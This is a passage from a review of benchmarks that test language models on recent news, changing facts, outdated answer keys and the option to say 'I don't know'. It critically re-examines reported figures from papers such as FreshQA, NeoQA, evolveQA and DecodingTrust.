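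Without the article, the models scored between 26.6% (a Llama model with 1 billion parameters) and 60.0% (GPT-4o). With the article, nearly all models of 3 billion parameters or more scored between 90% and 97%, while those of 1 billion or fewer scored only 55% to 59%. Even a model of about 3 billion parameters can therefore usually understand an ordinary news report, and larger models do little better. Size mattered less for fresh news than for established knowledge. The largest Gemma 3 model scored 23 points higher than the smallest on OKBench without the article, but 53 points higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge.

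GPT-4o could have scored 60% without knowing more than half of the day's news. In about a quarter of their judgements, reviewers rejected a question as not fresh, and Li, Xu and colleagues note that some questions concern stories that had been in the news for months. A test with invented news suggests that the wording of the options may also have helped.

### Invented news

NeoQA, by Glockner and colleagues, uses invented events, which need not enter the training data as real events eventually do. It consists of 15 fictional news stories, each told in ten successive events, and 1,800 articles about them. GPT-4o wrote all of it. The researchers checked the names of people, companies and places against Wikipedia to avoid real ones. To stop GPT-4o from retelling a real story under new names, they had it propose several incompatible continuations after each event and picked one at random.

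A closed-book model should therefore score no better than chance. GPT-4 Turbo scored 24.4%, about chance, on four-option questions about how much time had passed between two events, but 53.6% on questions that required combining two facts. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious clues in the questions it got right, and suspect that a language model's invented answers contain statistical patterns that another language model can detect. So on any test with machine-written options, including OKBench, a closed-book score far above chance does not prove that the model knew anything about the events.

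NeoQA mainly tests whether models notice that evidence is missing. Each question comes with a set of articles and seven answer options, one of which is "unanswerable". In one story, a food blogger called Selvia Renek publishes an investigation under a particular hashtag and later questions whether a certification programme is robust enough. The question is what the investigation's author questioned about the programme. If the researchers remove the articles that identify Renek as the author, the remaining ones still report her doubts but do not show that she is the person in the question, so the correct answer is "unanswerable".

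Since a model could do well on these cases by always declining, the score combines accuracy a on answerable questions with accuracy u on unanswerable ones:

ADTScore = 2au / (a + u)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. A model with a = 90% and u = 20% scores 33%, while one with 60% on both scores 60%. The best of the seven open models, Qwen2.5 32B, scored 53.2. On a smaller sample, GPT-4 Turbo answered 88% of the answerable two-fact questions correctly but recognised only 25.3% of the questions with missing evidence. This fell to 15% when the question contained a false assumption or a detail that no article confirmed.

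When only the connecting fact was missing, as with Renek, 70% to 91% of the models' errors were the answer that would have been right with full evidence. In ordinary use, this might be a reasonable guess, since Renek is the obvious candidate, but a user who sees only the answer cannot tell that it is a guess. The experiment used only models from 2024 or earlier, so its percentages should not be taken as estimates for current models.

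### News photographs

Images make it harder to look things up, because a photograph gives a search engine no words to match. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge*, built LiveVQA from news photographs, YouTube videos and scientific papers that appeared between April 2024 and May 2025. The test set has 1,500 images with two questions each. The first asks the model to identify something in the picture, such as a person, place or event. The second requires further facts about it, such as the reason for the event. The table gives accuracy on the news photographs, in per cent:

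| System | Identification | Further facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no search | 27.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1, text search | 25.0 | 3.6 |
| o3, built-in image search | 33.6 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4.1, separate image search tool | 42.0 | 27.2 |

Text search did not help GPT-4.1, and it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's identification score from 28.0% to 17.6%. Image search raised GPT-4.1's score on the harder questions fivefold, though the model still got almost three quarters of them wrong. The main obstacle was evidently the first step, connecting the picture to an event that other pages describe in words.

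The scores without search are a poor measure of how much the models missed after their cutoffs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's cutoff was January 2025, so many of the images predate it. Fu and colleagues also removed questions that half of a group of four models could answer, then tested the same four models on the rest. This filtering may explain why Qwen2.5-VL 72B, which was in the group, scored 12.4% on identification while the 7B version, which was not, scored 20.2%. Fu and colleagues suggest that differences in training data explain the gap.

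Similar test sets are much smaller than LiveVQA's full collection of 107,143 questions. *Glance-or-Gaze* (2026), a paper on training models to search selectively, describes two of them. MMSearch has 300 hand-collected items chosen to require searching, and Dyn-VQA has 1,452 questions that also require the model to plan what to search for and when.

### Whether search makes these tests obsolete

Models with search now answer most questions about written news correctly. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gave six chatbots 150 new questions a day for 14 days, covering six world regions. On average, the chatbots answered 88.1% correctly. Gemini 3 Flash got about 1 in 22 questions wrong, and GPT-5 about 1 in 7. The best systems on RealTime QA scored around 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s in 2024. The questions differ, so this is only a rough measure of progress, but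 the best chatbots are now close to the 96.7% that people using Google scored on RealTime QA.

Questions about events after a model's training cutoff may not show how it copes with distribution shift if it can look up the answers. One response is to write questions that are harder to look up. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) automatically generates questions from recent news. Answering them requires several searches and page visits, so they test a model's searching as well as its reading.

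Another reply is that these tests still measure something useful, namely retrieval and the handling of missing evidence. A simple formula separates the parts:

accuracy = f · r + (1 − f) · g

Here f is the share of questions for which the search finds the answer, r is the model's accuracy when it has the right article, and g is its accuracy when it does not. For Llama 3.1 8B on OKBench, r was 94.8% and g, measured without any articles, was 30.9%. Li, Xu and colleagues gave the model the top three articles from each of several search methods. With BM25, a decades-old method that matches keywords, the model scored 93.5%, which implies that f was about 98%. With DPR, a neural method that matches texts by meaning, it scored 77.7%, which implies that f was about 73%. When the collection grew from one day of news to ten, the scores fell to 91.2% with BM25 and 68.6% with DPR.

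The same model's score on the same news therefore differed by 16 to 23 points depending on the search method. BM25's advantage may be smaller in real use, because GPT-4.1 wrote the questions from the articles and probably reused their names and phrases, which a user might not know. But the result shows that the search method alone can greatly change an open-book score.

Retrieval errors are harder to separate from reading errors in commercial products. According to *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), Gemini's built-in search does not show its results, so outsiders cannot sort its errors as Kasai and colleagues did for GPT-3. The study works around this by having OpenAI models run the searches and return only a list of results. *Retrieved but Not Read* controls retrieval by giving every model the same ten search results for each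 question, and records how often a model answers from the short previews without opening a page.

A model also has to identify which questions require a search. *RetrievalQA* (Zhang, Fang and Chen, 2024) collects 1,271 questions that GPT-4 could not answer without searching. Most are about obscure facts, and the rest come from RealTime QA and FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change. When asked whether it needed to look up each answer, GPT-3.5 answered yes for only 49% of the questions, and GPT-4 for 68% of a smaller sample. GPT-3.5 got 20.8% of the questions right when it searched only after answering yes, and 38.2% when it always searched. Adding the current date and a few examples to the prompt raised the share of questions it searched for to 86% and its accuracy to 35.8%.

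Since every question in that set required a search, a model that always answered yes would have had a perfect search rate. The small Phi-2 model answered yes 94% of the time, more often than GPT-4, but this may reflect a general tendency to answer yes rather than better detection of its own limits. Still, GPT-3.5's failures fit Pęzik and colleagues' warning that models with search may not identify when they need it. The models did better on news than on obscure facts, perhaps because news questions often contain words such as "recent" or "last week".

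The objection is therefore mostly right about straightforward news quizzes. Once a model has the article, such a quiz tests how well it reads ordinary prose, and Lazaridou and colleagues found that a missing year of training text made no difference to reading. A score of 95% with search is evidence that the search works, not that the model is robust to distribution shift. Tests of missing evidence don't require recent events either. NeoQA uses invented events, and new or invented events are better than old ones only because the model cannot supply the missing evidence from memory.

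High accuracy makes the remaining errors more important. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* argues that people will rely on a system with a 5% error rate in ways they would not if the rate were 30%. But at 5%, a system would get only one or two questions wrong on a weekly quiz of 30, too few to show what kind of question causes the errors. Finding a pattern takes either thousands of questions, which automated tests can supply, or questions that deliberately withhold the evidence.

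## Questions whose answers change, and answer keys that go out of date

RealTime QA and its successors replace their questions as the news changes. Other tests keep the same questions and update the answers. This makes it possible to distinguish a model that has learned an outdated answer, such as the name of the previous prime minister, from one that gives an answer that was never correct and may have learned nothing about the topic. If nobody updates a test's answer key as facts change, it will eventually mark correct answers wrong.

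### Questions with a date attached

One question in *StreamingQA* asks how many countries have committed to a net zero target as of today's date. The answer depends on the date, which here is February 24, 2020. Liška, Kočiský and colleagues (2022) attached a date to every question in the dataset. They drew articles from about 11 million English news reports published between 2007 and 2020, and for each article they drew, they chose a date in 2020 when someone might ask about it. A person or a language model then wrote the question. About half the questions concern an article from the month before the question date, and the rest concern articles from any time since 2007. After reviewers removed ambiguous questions, the test sets contained 8,758 questions written by people and 27,620 generated ones.

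Liška and colleagues used the questions to compare ways of keeping a model current. Updating a model on each month's news worked reasonably well without making it forget older news, and each update took 95% fewer training steps than retraining from scratch. For open-book systems, adding new articles to the search index quickly improved results, but systems whose language model had no training data from after 2019 still did worse than systems with a retrained model.

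That seems to conflict with Lazaridou and colleagues' finding that a missing year of training text made no difference to reading comprehension. But their reading test supplied the right article, while the systems here had to work from 20 or more retrieved passages, some of them irrelevant or contradictory. A model already trained on the new names may be better at picking out the relevant passage. Consistent with this, updating the model helped most with names that appear often in the news, for which a search returns many similar articles.

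Each question in StreamingQA has a date, so its answer stays correct. However, the dataset stops in 2020, so it tests current models only on events that predate them.

### FreshQA and its hand-updated answers

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, made the opposite choice. The 600 questions in their test, FreshQA, have no dates, and people revise the answers. The questions fall into four equal groups:

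| Type | How often the answer changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | Almost never | Which breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II famous for keeping? |
| Slow-changing | Over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? |
| Fast-changing | Within a year or less | What is Brad Pitt's most recent film? |
| False-premise | Not applicable | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? |

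Djokovic did not play in that tournament, and a model gets credit only if it points this out. A question can move from one group to another. For example, a question about how long Elon Musk had been married to his current spouse had a false premise in 2023, but would become fast-changing if he remarried.

Vu and colleagues scored each response in two ways. Relaxed scoring is based only on the main answer, while Strict scoring gives no credit if any claim in the response is false or out of date. In April 2023, models without web access scored between 0.8% and 46.4% under Relaxed scoring and between 0.8% and 32.0% under Strict. Larger models were not reliably better on questions with fast-changing answers. On questions with false premises, T5 and Google's PaLM scored at most 1.6% at any size, while GPT-4 reached 66.9% under Relaxed scoring, which suggests that OpenAI had trained its models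 to challenge such questions.

GPT-4 never scored above 15% on fast-changing questions, but it declined to answer 60% of them, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. FreshQA gives no credit for declining, so low scores on these questions reflect both outdated answers and sensible refusals. Some correct answers are also due to luck. A model trained in 2021 could name *Succession* as the latest winner of the Emmy for best drama series because the show had won in 2020 and happened to win again.

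When Vu and colleagues put Google search results into the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose by 32.6 points under Relaxed scoring and 49.0 under Strict. Developers have long since replaced the models in that study. More recent tests of changed facts, such as *Retrieved but Not Read*, use questions too different from the study's to show how much closed-book models have improved.

Keeping the answers current takes continuing work. For FreshQA, Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers change more than once a week and gave each remaining question a date for its next review. Li and colleagues, who built the automated OKBench, point out that this upkeep is costly and depends on a single team. Because the answers are updated, two FreshQA scores are comparable only if they are based on the same version of the answer key.

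### Old answers from models that could have learned the new ones

A model may give an outdated answer even if the fact changed well before its training cutoff. In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested this with evolveQA, a set of questions drawn from dated announcements about the cloud services Amazon AWS and Microsoft Azure, and from World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. For example, the number of AWS regions offering the search service Kendra rose from four to five and then to seven. The correct answer for each model is the latest one published before its cutoff. There are 717 questions for a cutoff of August 2023 and 922 for a cutoff of August 2024.

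For comparison, the researchers wrote 1,032 to 1,220 questions, depending on the cutoff, about unchanged facts from the same sources. The table shows results for two of the 12 models, in per cent. The first three columns of figures are for answers in the model's own words.

| Model and source | Unchanged facts, correct | Changed facts, correct | Changed facts, outdated | Changed facts, correct with options |
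|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, AWS | 55.4 | 29.6 | 42.9 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, Azure | 49.8 | 29.5 | 45.3 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5 mini, WHO | 71.4 | 50.6 | 30.8 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AWS | 20.3 | 14.4 | 42.9 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Azure | 16.9 | 17.6 | 34.6 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WHO | 45.7 | 27.4 | 38.4 | 67.4 |

All 12 models were less accurate on changed facts than on unchanged ones, by 6 to 26 points for AWS and 8 to 31 points for the WHO. The paper gives these losses as percentages, but they are percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest loss, with its accuracy on the WHO questions falling by more than half, from 60.7% to 29.4%. On Azure, losses reached 27 points, but Llama 3.1 8B was no less accurate on changed facts, probably because it could answer few Azure questions even when the facts hadn't changed.

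Errors in the answer key can explain only part of these losses. When the researchers checked 100 questions by hand, about 92% of the key's answers were correct, so errors could lower a model's score by about 8 points at most. That could account for the smallest losses, but not those of 20 or 30 points. The changed facts may also have been more obscure than the unchanged ones. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark based on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, has a closer control because it compares administrative units that the reform changed with units that the reform didn't change.

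When the models could choose from a list of answers, their accuracy on changed facts rose by 22 to 54 percentage points. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the current answers but fail to recall them in free text. Their most direct evidence comes from questions to which a model had given an outdated answer in free text. Given options for the same questions, the models picked the current answer 45% of the time for AWS, 41% for Azure and 32% for the WHO.

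Guessing accounts for much of this. If there were four options and a model knew the answer to a share k of these questions and guessed the rest, it would be right on

k + (1 − k) · 0.25

of them. Solving for k gives 27% for AWS, 22% for Azure and 10% for the WHO. The true shares could be higher, because a model that believes the old answer and sees it listed will choose it instead of guessing. They could also be lower, because a model might eliminate implausible options. When the researchers looked only at questions that listed an outdated answer among the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on AWS fell from 63% to 48%.

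The gap is therefore good evidence that recognising an answer is easier than producing it, and that models sometimes store a newer fact but fail to produce it. It does not show that this is what usually happens. Models may recall older facts more easily because more text repeats them. Cheng and colleagues found that even new releases of Common Crawl contain many old versions of Wikipedia pages. Telling the models the current date generally did not help, but naming the exact product and attribute being asked about raised accuracy by up to 11%.

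It is also uncertain how many of the documents were in the models' training data. The researchers used a statistical test to estimate which documents Llama 3.1 8B had been trained on. The test flagged 77% to 82% of the documents from before the cutoff, but also 50% to 71% of those from after it, which cannot have been in the training data. For some questions, the model may never have been trained on the new answer.

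### Rewording the date

Even when the question does state a time, a model may make little use of it. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, found that a Mistral model named Nawaz Sharif as Pakistan's prime minister in 1992, which is correct, but also in 1970, 1995 and 2010. They then tested six models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 3,000 questions from the *New York Times* archive that ended with a year. One test replaced the year with a relative expression, so that "in 2019" became "5 years ago". Another removed it. The table gives the share of all questions that each model answered correctly, in per cent:

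| Model | With the year | With the year and with "… years ago" | With the year and with no date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.3 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 29.8 | 17.6 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 | 43.3 | 30.5 | 23.0 |

Llama lost half of its correct answers with the relative date, and losses across the six models ranged from 28% to 50%. The models could all work out which year was five years ago when asked directly, so arithmetic did not cause the losses. Llama did no better with a relative date than with no date at all, which suggests that it hardly used the expression. GPT-4 retained noticeably more correct answers with the relative date than with no date, so it used at least some of the information.

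Two features of the test probably make the effect look larger. The archive covers 1987 to 2007, so a typical question would say something like "27 years ago", and news reports rarely date events that way. The last two columns also count only questions that the model got right both times. Any rewording will change some answers, as Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found with irrelevant text, and this count includes answers that became wrong but not those that became right. When Wallat and colleagues moved the year to the front of the question, total accuracy rose slightly for every model, but they do not report how many individual answers changed. Without that figure, it is unclear how much of the 50% is due to relative dates rather than to rewording in general.

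All six models kept more than half of their correct answers when the year was missing, so many benchmark questions that mention a year can be answered without using the year.

### Documents that replace one another

In law and regulation, an old answer can remain correct for events that happened while the old rule was in force. Suppose one customs order sets a duty of 5% from July 2019 and another raises it to 10% from July 2022. For goods imported in March 2022, the answer is still 5%, even if someone asks after the increase. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, use the term "version resolution" for finding the version in force on a given date. Their benchmark, TIDE, has 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. The documents mix Bangla and English, and nearly all of them give dates in two calendars.

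Some questions state the date, while others give a starting date and an offset, such as "three years later". In another task, the prompt opens with a false statement based on the wrong version, which the model must disregard. The models answer from memory, with the correct documents, or with documents found by a search.

Answers in the model's own words are scored on both dates and meaning. If the reference answer contains one date, the right date earns half a point and the right meaning earns the other half, but a response with the wrong date scores zero even if everything else is right. If the reference answer contains several dates, each earns an equal share of the first half-point, and the model gets the second half only if all the dates and the meaning are correct. A response with only one of two dates right therefore scores 0.25.

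The best of nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaged 68.5% across the tasks. The best score was 59.7% when the model had to infer the date and 26.7% when the prompt began with the wrong version. The margin of error on that last task is about ±8 points because it has only 116 questions, but the weakness is still clear. Credit also requires the correct date, so some models may have noticed that the statement was wrong without being able to replace it.

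The models in TIDE often gave a confident answer from memory instead of using the official text they were given. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) largely removes that conflict between memory and text by using stories in which the facts keep changing. In its benchmark, OAKS, models read a text in pieces of about 2,000 tokens and answer the same questions after each piece. OAKS has two datasets, one of short artificial facts scattered through long texts and one of 39 novels. The correct answer to each question changes 4.7 times on average.

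The model answers after each piece, and its score is the share of those answers that are correct. Suppose a character is in London for the first four of ten pieces, in Paris for the next three and in Rome for the last three. A model that always updates its answer one piece late scores 80%, one that never answers Paris but is otherwise correct scores 70%, and one that always answers London scores 40%.

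Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.3% on the artificial texts and 75.5% on the novels, where guessing would earn roughly 18%. The 14 models averaged 39.4% and 57.5%. They did worse on questions whose answers changed often. On the novels, they scored 65.4% on the least changeable group of questions and 53.0% on the most changeable. Some models changed their answers when nothing had happened, while others kept an answer after it had stopped being true. Retrieving the most relevant pieces instead of supplying the whole text made little difference on average, but it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on the artificial texts from 66.3% to 51.3%, probably because every earlier location of a character is relevant to the question of where that character is now.

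In OAKS, the model has been given every change it needs, so a training cutoff does not explain its errors. Models would therefore sometimes give outdated answers even if developers retrained them every day.

### Stale answer keys

A benchmark can go out of date, just as a model can. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, asks which country has the largest population, and its stored answer is China. A model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in five popular benchmarks.

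They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions and then looked up each answer on the web on July 18 and 19, 2025. Their system searched Wikipedia first, and GPT-4o mini extracted an answer from the results. If Wikipedia did not have the answer, the system split the question into smaller ones and searched Google until Qwen2.5 14B classified the evidence as sufficient or the system reached 15 searches. Only 22.3% of the answers came from Wikipedia.

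For each question, let y be the answer in the key, y* the answer found on the web and ŷ the tested model's answer. The three measures are

Dataset Drift Score = share of questions with y ≠ y*

Evaluation Misleading Rate = share of questions with ŷ = y* and ŷ ≠ y

Temporal Alignment Gap = (share with ŷ = y*) − (share with ŷ = y)

The population question adds to the drift score whatever the model answers. If the model answers "India", the question also adds to the misleading rate and counts +1 towards the gap. "China" counts −1 towards the gap, and "Brazil" counts zero. A positive gap means that the model's answers match the web more often than they match the key. The gap was positive in 70% of model-benchmark pairs.

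The table gives the results in per cent, except for the gap, which is in points. The drift, misleading rate and gap cover only the time-sensitive questions.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive share | Reported drift | Drift possible given GPT-4o mini's scores | GPT-4o mini's misleading rate | GPT-4o mini's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2 | 37.1 | 32–68 | 19.9 | +7.6 |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8 | 63.8 | 30–39 | 17.1 | +4.4 |
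| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2 | 24.2 | 35–87 | 24.1 | +13.0 |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6 | 36.9 | 31–72 | 23.1 | +15.6 |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2 | 28.3 | 29–82 | 22.1 | +14.9 |

The highest and lowest drift scores, 64% for BoolQ and 24% for Natural Questions, cannot both be right, and probably both are wrong. GPT-4o mini agreed with the web on 77.8% of BoolQ questions, made up of 17.1% where it agreed with the web alone and 60.7% where it agreed with both the web and the key. It agreed with the key alone on another 12.7%. The web and the key therefore agreed on at least 60.7% of questions and disagreed on at least 29.8% (17.1% plus 12.7%), so drift must be between 29.8% and 39.3%. The same calculation for Natural Questions gives a minimum of 35.1%, well above the reported 24.2%.

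Occasional errors in matching answers could explain SelfAware's discrepancy of about a point, but not these discrepancies. Both figures also match, to two decimal places, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on the same benchmarks in another of the paper's tables, so they may be copying errors. The corrected figures still support the paper's finding that many keys are out of date, since about 30% or more of the time-sensitive answers in every benchmark disagree with the web, but they don't support its claim that BoolQ has aged the most.

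The effect on a benchmark's overall score is much smaller, because most questions are not time-sensitive. GPT-4o mini lost credit for up-to-date answers on about 0.4% of all TriviaQA questions and 4.5% of all TruthfulQA questions. It also got credit for outdated answers that matched the old keys, which offset part of the loss. On balance, updating the key would raise its TruthfulQA score by about 3 points, which could change the ranking of models with similar scores.

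BoolQ's questions come with passages, which are old too. Including them moved GPT-4o mini's gap from +4.4 to −14.9 points, so its answers now matched the key more often than they matched the web. BoolQ is a reading test, so a model that answers from the passage is doing the task as designed, though Jiang and colleagues treat the shift as outdated text misleading the model. When a model's memory conflicts with the text, how it should answer depends on which is more recent, and that may not be clear from the prompt. In *When Facts Change* (not the evolveQA paper), Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar report that models often behave inconsistently in such conflicts, and investigate whether knowing how likely a fact is to change could help resolve them.

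### How far to trust the automated check

All three measures depend on y* being correct. Three reviewers checked 105 of the retrieved answers and accepted 89.5%, with only moderate agreement. The paper describes their task both as judging whether the answer was factually correct and as judging whether it matched the evidence found. These are different tests, because an answer that matches old evidence can still be wrong.

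Retrieval errors can raise or lower the drift score. If 10.5% of the retrieved answers are wrong and none of these matches the key, a true drift of 30% would appear as 37%. In the other direction, Qwen2.5 14B was instructed to accept evidence that was not the most recent, so the system could retrieve an outdated fact that matched the outdated key and record no drift. A useful control would be to run the same system on questions whose answers cannot change, since any disagreement there must come from errors in the key, the search or the matching.

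GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 14B helped to produce the web answers and were also among the eight models tested. GPT-4o mini had the highest misleading rate on four of the benchmarks, and Qwen2.5 14B had the highest on the fifth, SelfAware. Jiang and colleagues attribute these high rates to newer models having more current knowledge. However, a model's answers may also match web answers it helped to select because it makes the same mistakes in both roles.

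Automated retrieval is therefore better suited to flagging answers for a person to check than to replacing the key. Attaching a date to each question avoids the problem, because China remains the right answer to a question about the most populous country in 2015. But a dated question soon stops testing whether a model knows what is true now. An evaluator who wants to test that has to keep revising the key, and should also keep the old answers, with the dates they stopped being correct, to distinguish outdated answers from other wrong ones.

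## Trustworthiness suites and the option to say "I don't know"

A model that lacks an up-to-date answer can still respond well by declining to answer. FreshQA gives no credit for this, but some broader trustworthiness suites do. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives: toxicity, stereotype bias, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs altered to cause errors), out-of-distribution robustness, robustness to misleading examples in the prompt, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. The out-of-distribution tests cover unusual writing styles, news from after the training data, and prompts whose worked examples come from another style or subject.

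### Film reviews in the style of the Bible

For the style test, Wang and colleagues took 872 sentences from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They made small changes, such as misspellings or Shakespearean words ("doth" for "do"), and had a paraphrasing model rewrite whole sentences in four styles. At p = 0, the model always chose the most probable next word, which kept the rewrites closer to the original meaning. At p = 0.6, it sometimes chose less probable words, which brought the rewrites closer to the target style.

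GPT-3.5 classified 88.65% of the original sentences correctly and GPT-4 94.38%. Shakespearean words cost them 5.4 and 1.7 points. The table gives their accuracy on the rewritten sentences, in per cent:

| Style | GPT-3.5, p = 0 | GPT-3.5, p = 0.6 | GPT-4, p = 0 | GPT-4, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 82.00 | 80.96 | 90.37 | 90.60 |
| Shakespeare | 80.05 | 64.56 | 89.11 | 83.14 |
| Bible | 70.99 | 63.07 | 84.52 | 83.14 |
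| Romantic poetry | 68.58 | 69.27 | 86.01 | 85.78 |

In the Bible style at p = 0.6, GPT-3.5 lost 25.6 points of accuracy and GPT-4 lost 11.2. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is more robust, but it also started with higher accuracy. Testing whether it did better than that starting accuracy predicts would require a trend line fitted to many models, because a line through only two always fits both exactly. Both models' error rates roughly tripled, from 11.4% to 36.9% for GPT-3.5 and from 5.6% to 16.9% for GPT-4.

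*DecodingTrust* also gives scores for six open models with about 7 billion parameters. One of them, RedPajama-7B-Instruct, averaged 84.45% on the altered sentences, well above GPT-3.5's 75.01%, so general ability doesn't fully determine the score. But the suite doesn't list the open models' accuracy on the original sentences, so their results can't be used to draw the missing trend line.

Some of the rewritten sentences also lost their original meaning. One original uses a double negative to tell viewers they "wo n't not like" a character called Roger. The poetry version says they won't like him but keeps the old label. Testing people on the same sentences, as Miller, Krauth and colleagues did with their reading passages, would show how much of the drop comes from these changes in meaning.

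### News from 2020 and 2023

The knowledge test uses multiple-choice questions from the RealTime QA news quizzes. Wang and colleagues treated all 855 questions from 2020 as in-distribution, because GPT-4's knowledge generally extended to September 2021. They used 263 questions from January 6 to March 10, 2023 as the out-of-distribution set. The models answered both sets twice, once with the original options and once with "I don't know" as an extra option. They could also decline in their own words.

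*DecodingTrust* reports accuracy on all questions, the refusal rate (which includes "I don't know" answers) and "meaningful accuracy", which is accuracy on only the questions the model answered. A reliable model should answer most of the 2020 questions, decline most of the 2023 ones and have high meaningful accuracy on both. The first three columns of figures below are the published percentages, and the last three are the question counts calculated from them.

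| Model and year | Extra option | Accuracy | Meaningful accuracy | Refusal rate | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2020 | No | 73.45 | 87.34 | 15.91 | 628 | 91 | 136 |
| GPT-3.5, 2020 | Yes | 69.94 | 81.03 | 13.68 | 598 | 140 | 117 |
| GPT-4, 2020 | No | 77.43 | 90.81 | 14.74 | 662 | 67 | 126 |
| GPT-4, 2020 | Yes | 60.82 | 96.12 | 36.73 | 520 | 21 | 314 |
| GPT-3.5, 2023 | No | 44.49 | 69.23 | 35.74 | 117 | 52 | 94 |
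| GPT-3.5, 2023 | Yes | 32.32 | 65.38 | 50.57 | 85 | 45 | 133 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | No | 20.15 | 73.61 | 72.62 | 53 | 19 | 191 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Yes | 9.51 | 86.21 | 88.97 | 25 | 4 | 234 |

Without the "I don't know" option, GPT-4 gave 19 wrong answers to the 2023 questions and GPT-3.5 gave 52. GPT-4 still looks about twice as fragile when judged by accuracy, which fell by 57 points between the two years, compared with 29 for GPT-3.5.

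GPT-4 also used the "I don't know" option more prudently than GPT-3.5. When GPT-4 had the option, its errors fell from 67 to 21 on the 2020 questions and from 19 to 4 on the 2023 questions. On the 2020 questions, GPT-3.5 declined to answer slightly less often with the option than without it, and made 49 more errors.

GPT-4's caution avoided those 46 errors on the 2020 questions but also lost it 142 right answers. That is worthwhile only if an error does more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good. On the 2023 questions it lost 28 right answers to avoid 15 errors, which is worthwhile if an error does about twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

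GPT-4's meaningful accuracy on the 2023 questions rose from 73.6% to 86.2%, but the rise is uncertain because the second figure is based on only 29 answers. The 95% interval for that figure is about 68% to 96%.

### Examples in the prompt

In the third scenario, the prompt includes worked examples that may not match the test question. With eight ordinary film-review examples, GPT-3.5's accuracy on Shakespearean sentences (p = 0.6) rose from 64.6% to 67.7%, and with eight Shakespearean examples it rose to 74.2%. GPT-4 gained less from matching the style, scoring 86.8% with ordinary examples and 87.7% with Shakespearean ones.

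Wang and colleagues also placed five solved examples before each 2020 news question, taken either from the January 2021 news quizzes or from one of four subjects in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 77.4% to 85.1% with examples on global facts and to 84.4% with the news examples, but fell to 74.7% with examples on machine learning.

Much of this change came from refusals. GPT-4 declined 14.7% of the questions when given no examples, 3.5% after the global facts examples and 19.4% after the machine learning examples, although its knowledge of 2020 was the same each time. With the global facts examples, it answered about 96 more questions than with no examples and got 66 more right, so it had evidently been declining many questions it could answer.

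GPT-3.5, by contrast, became slightly less accurate with the five news examples. Its refusal rate fell from 15.9% to 1.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 11% to 27% of all questions, so its earlier refusals had mostly prevented errors.

### Scores that reward declining everything

For its overall ranking, *DecodingTrust* turns the results on the 2023 questions into a reliability score:

reliability = refusal rate + (1 − refusal rate) · meaningful accuracy

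This is the share of questions that the model either declined or got right, so a model that declines everything scores 100%. The published score averages the results with and without the "I don't know" option. This part of the ranking excludes the 2020 questions, which would expose a model that always declines.

Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 99.81, which corresponds to one wrong answer in 526 attempts, and GPT-4 scored 95.63. Greater knowledge is unlikely to explain Llama's lead, since it averaged only 37.9% on the 2020 questions with examples from other subjects, while GPT-4 averaged 78.9%. Llama must have declined nearly all the 2023 questions.

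Reliability put Llama-2-7B-Chat ahead of GPT-3.5 in the overall out-of-distribution score, which is the average of four parts: reliability, accuracy on altered styles, and accuracy with mismatched examples in each of the two tasks. Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 75.65 and GPT-3.5 scores 73.58, but without the reliability part they would score 67.6 and 71.4.

A model should answer some 2023 questions rather than decline them. GPT-4 correctly named the university where Carter G. Woodson, who helped found Black History Month, earned his doctorate in the early twentieth century. It also correctly named the Indian festival that falls in early March. The reliability score gives the same credit for declining such questions as for answering them.

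*TrustLLM*, a 2024 suite that tested 16 models, divides out-of-distribution robustness into detection and generalisation. Its detection test uses requests a model cannot meet by itself, such as those for live information, and treats a higher refusal rate as better. Like DecodingTrust's reliability score, this measure rewards a model that declines everything. The test also no longer suits models with web search, which should look up the information instead of refusing.

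To test generalisation, *TrustLLM* measures how well models classify product reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop, and diagnose patients in DDXPlus, a medical dataset. Both datasets date from 2022, after the training data of the earliest ChatGPT models ended. However, reviews posted in 2022 may resemble earlier ones, and the link between symptoms and diseases had not changed. These tests therefore measure ability on recently published tasks more than robustness to change over time.

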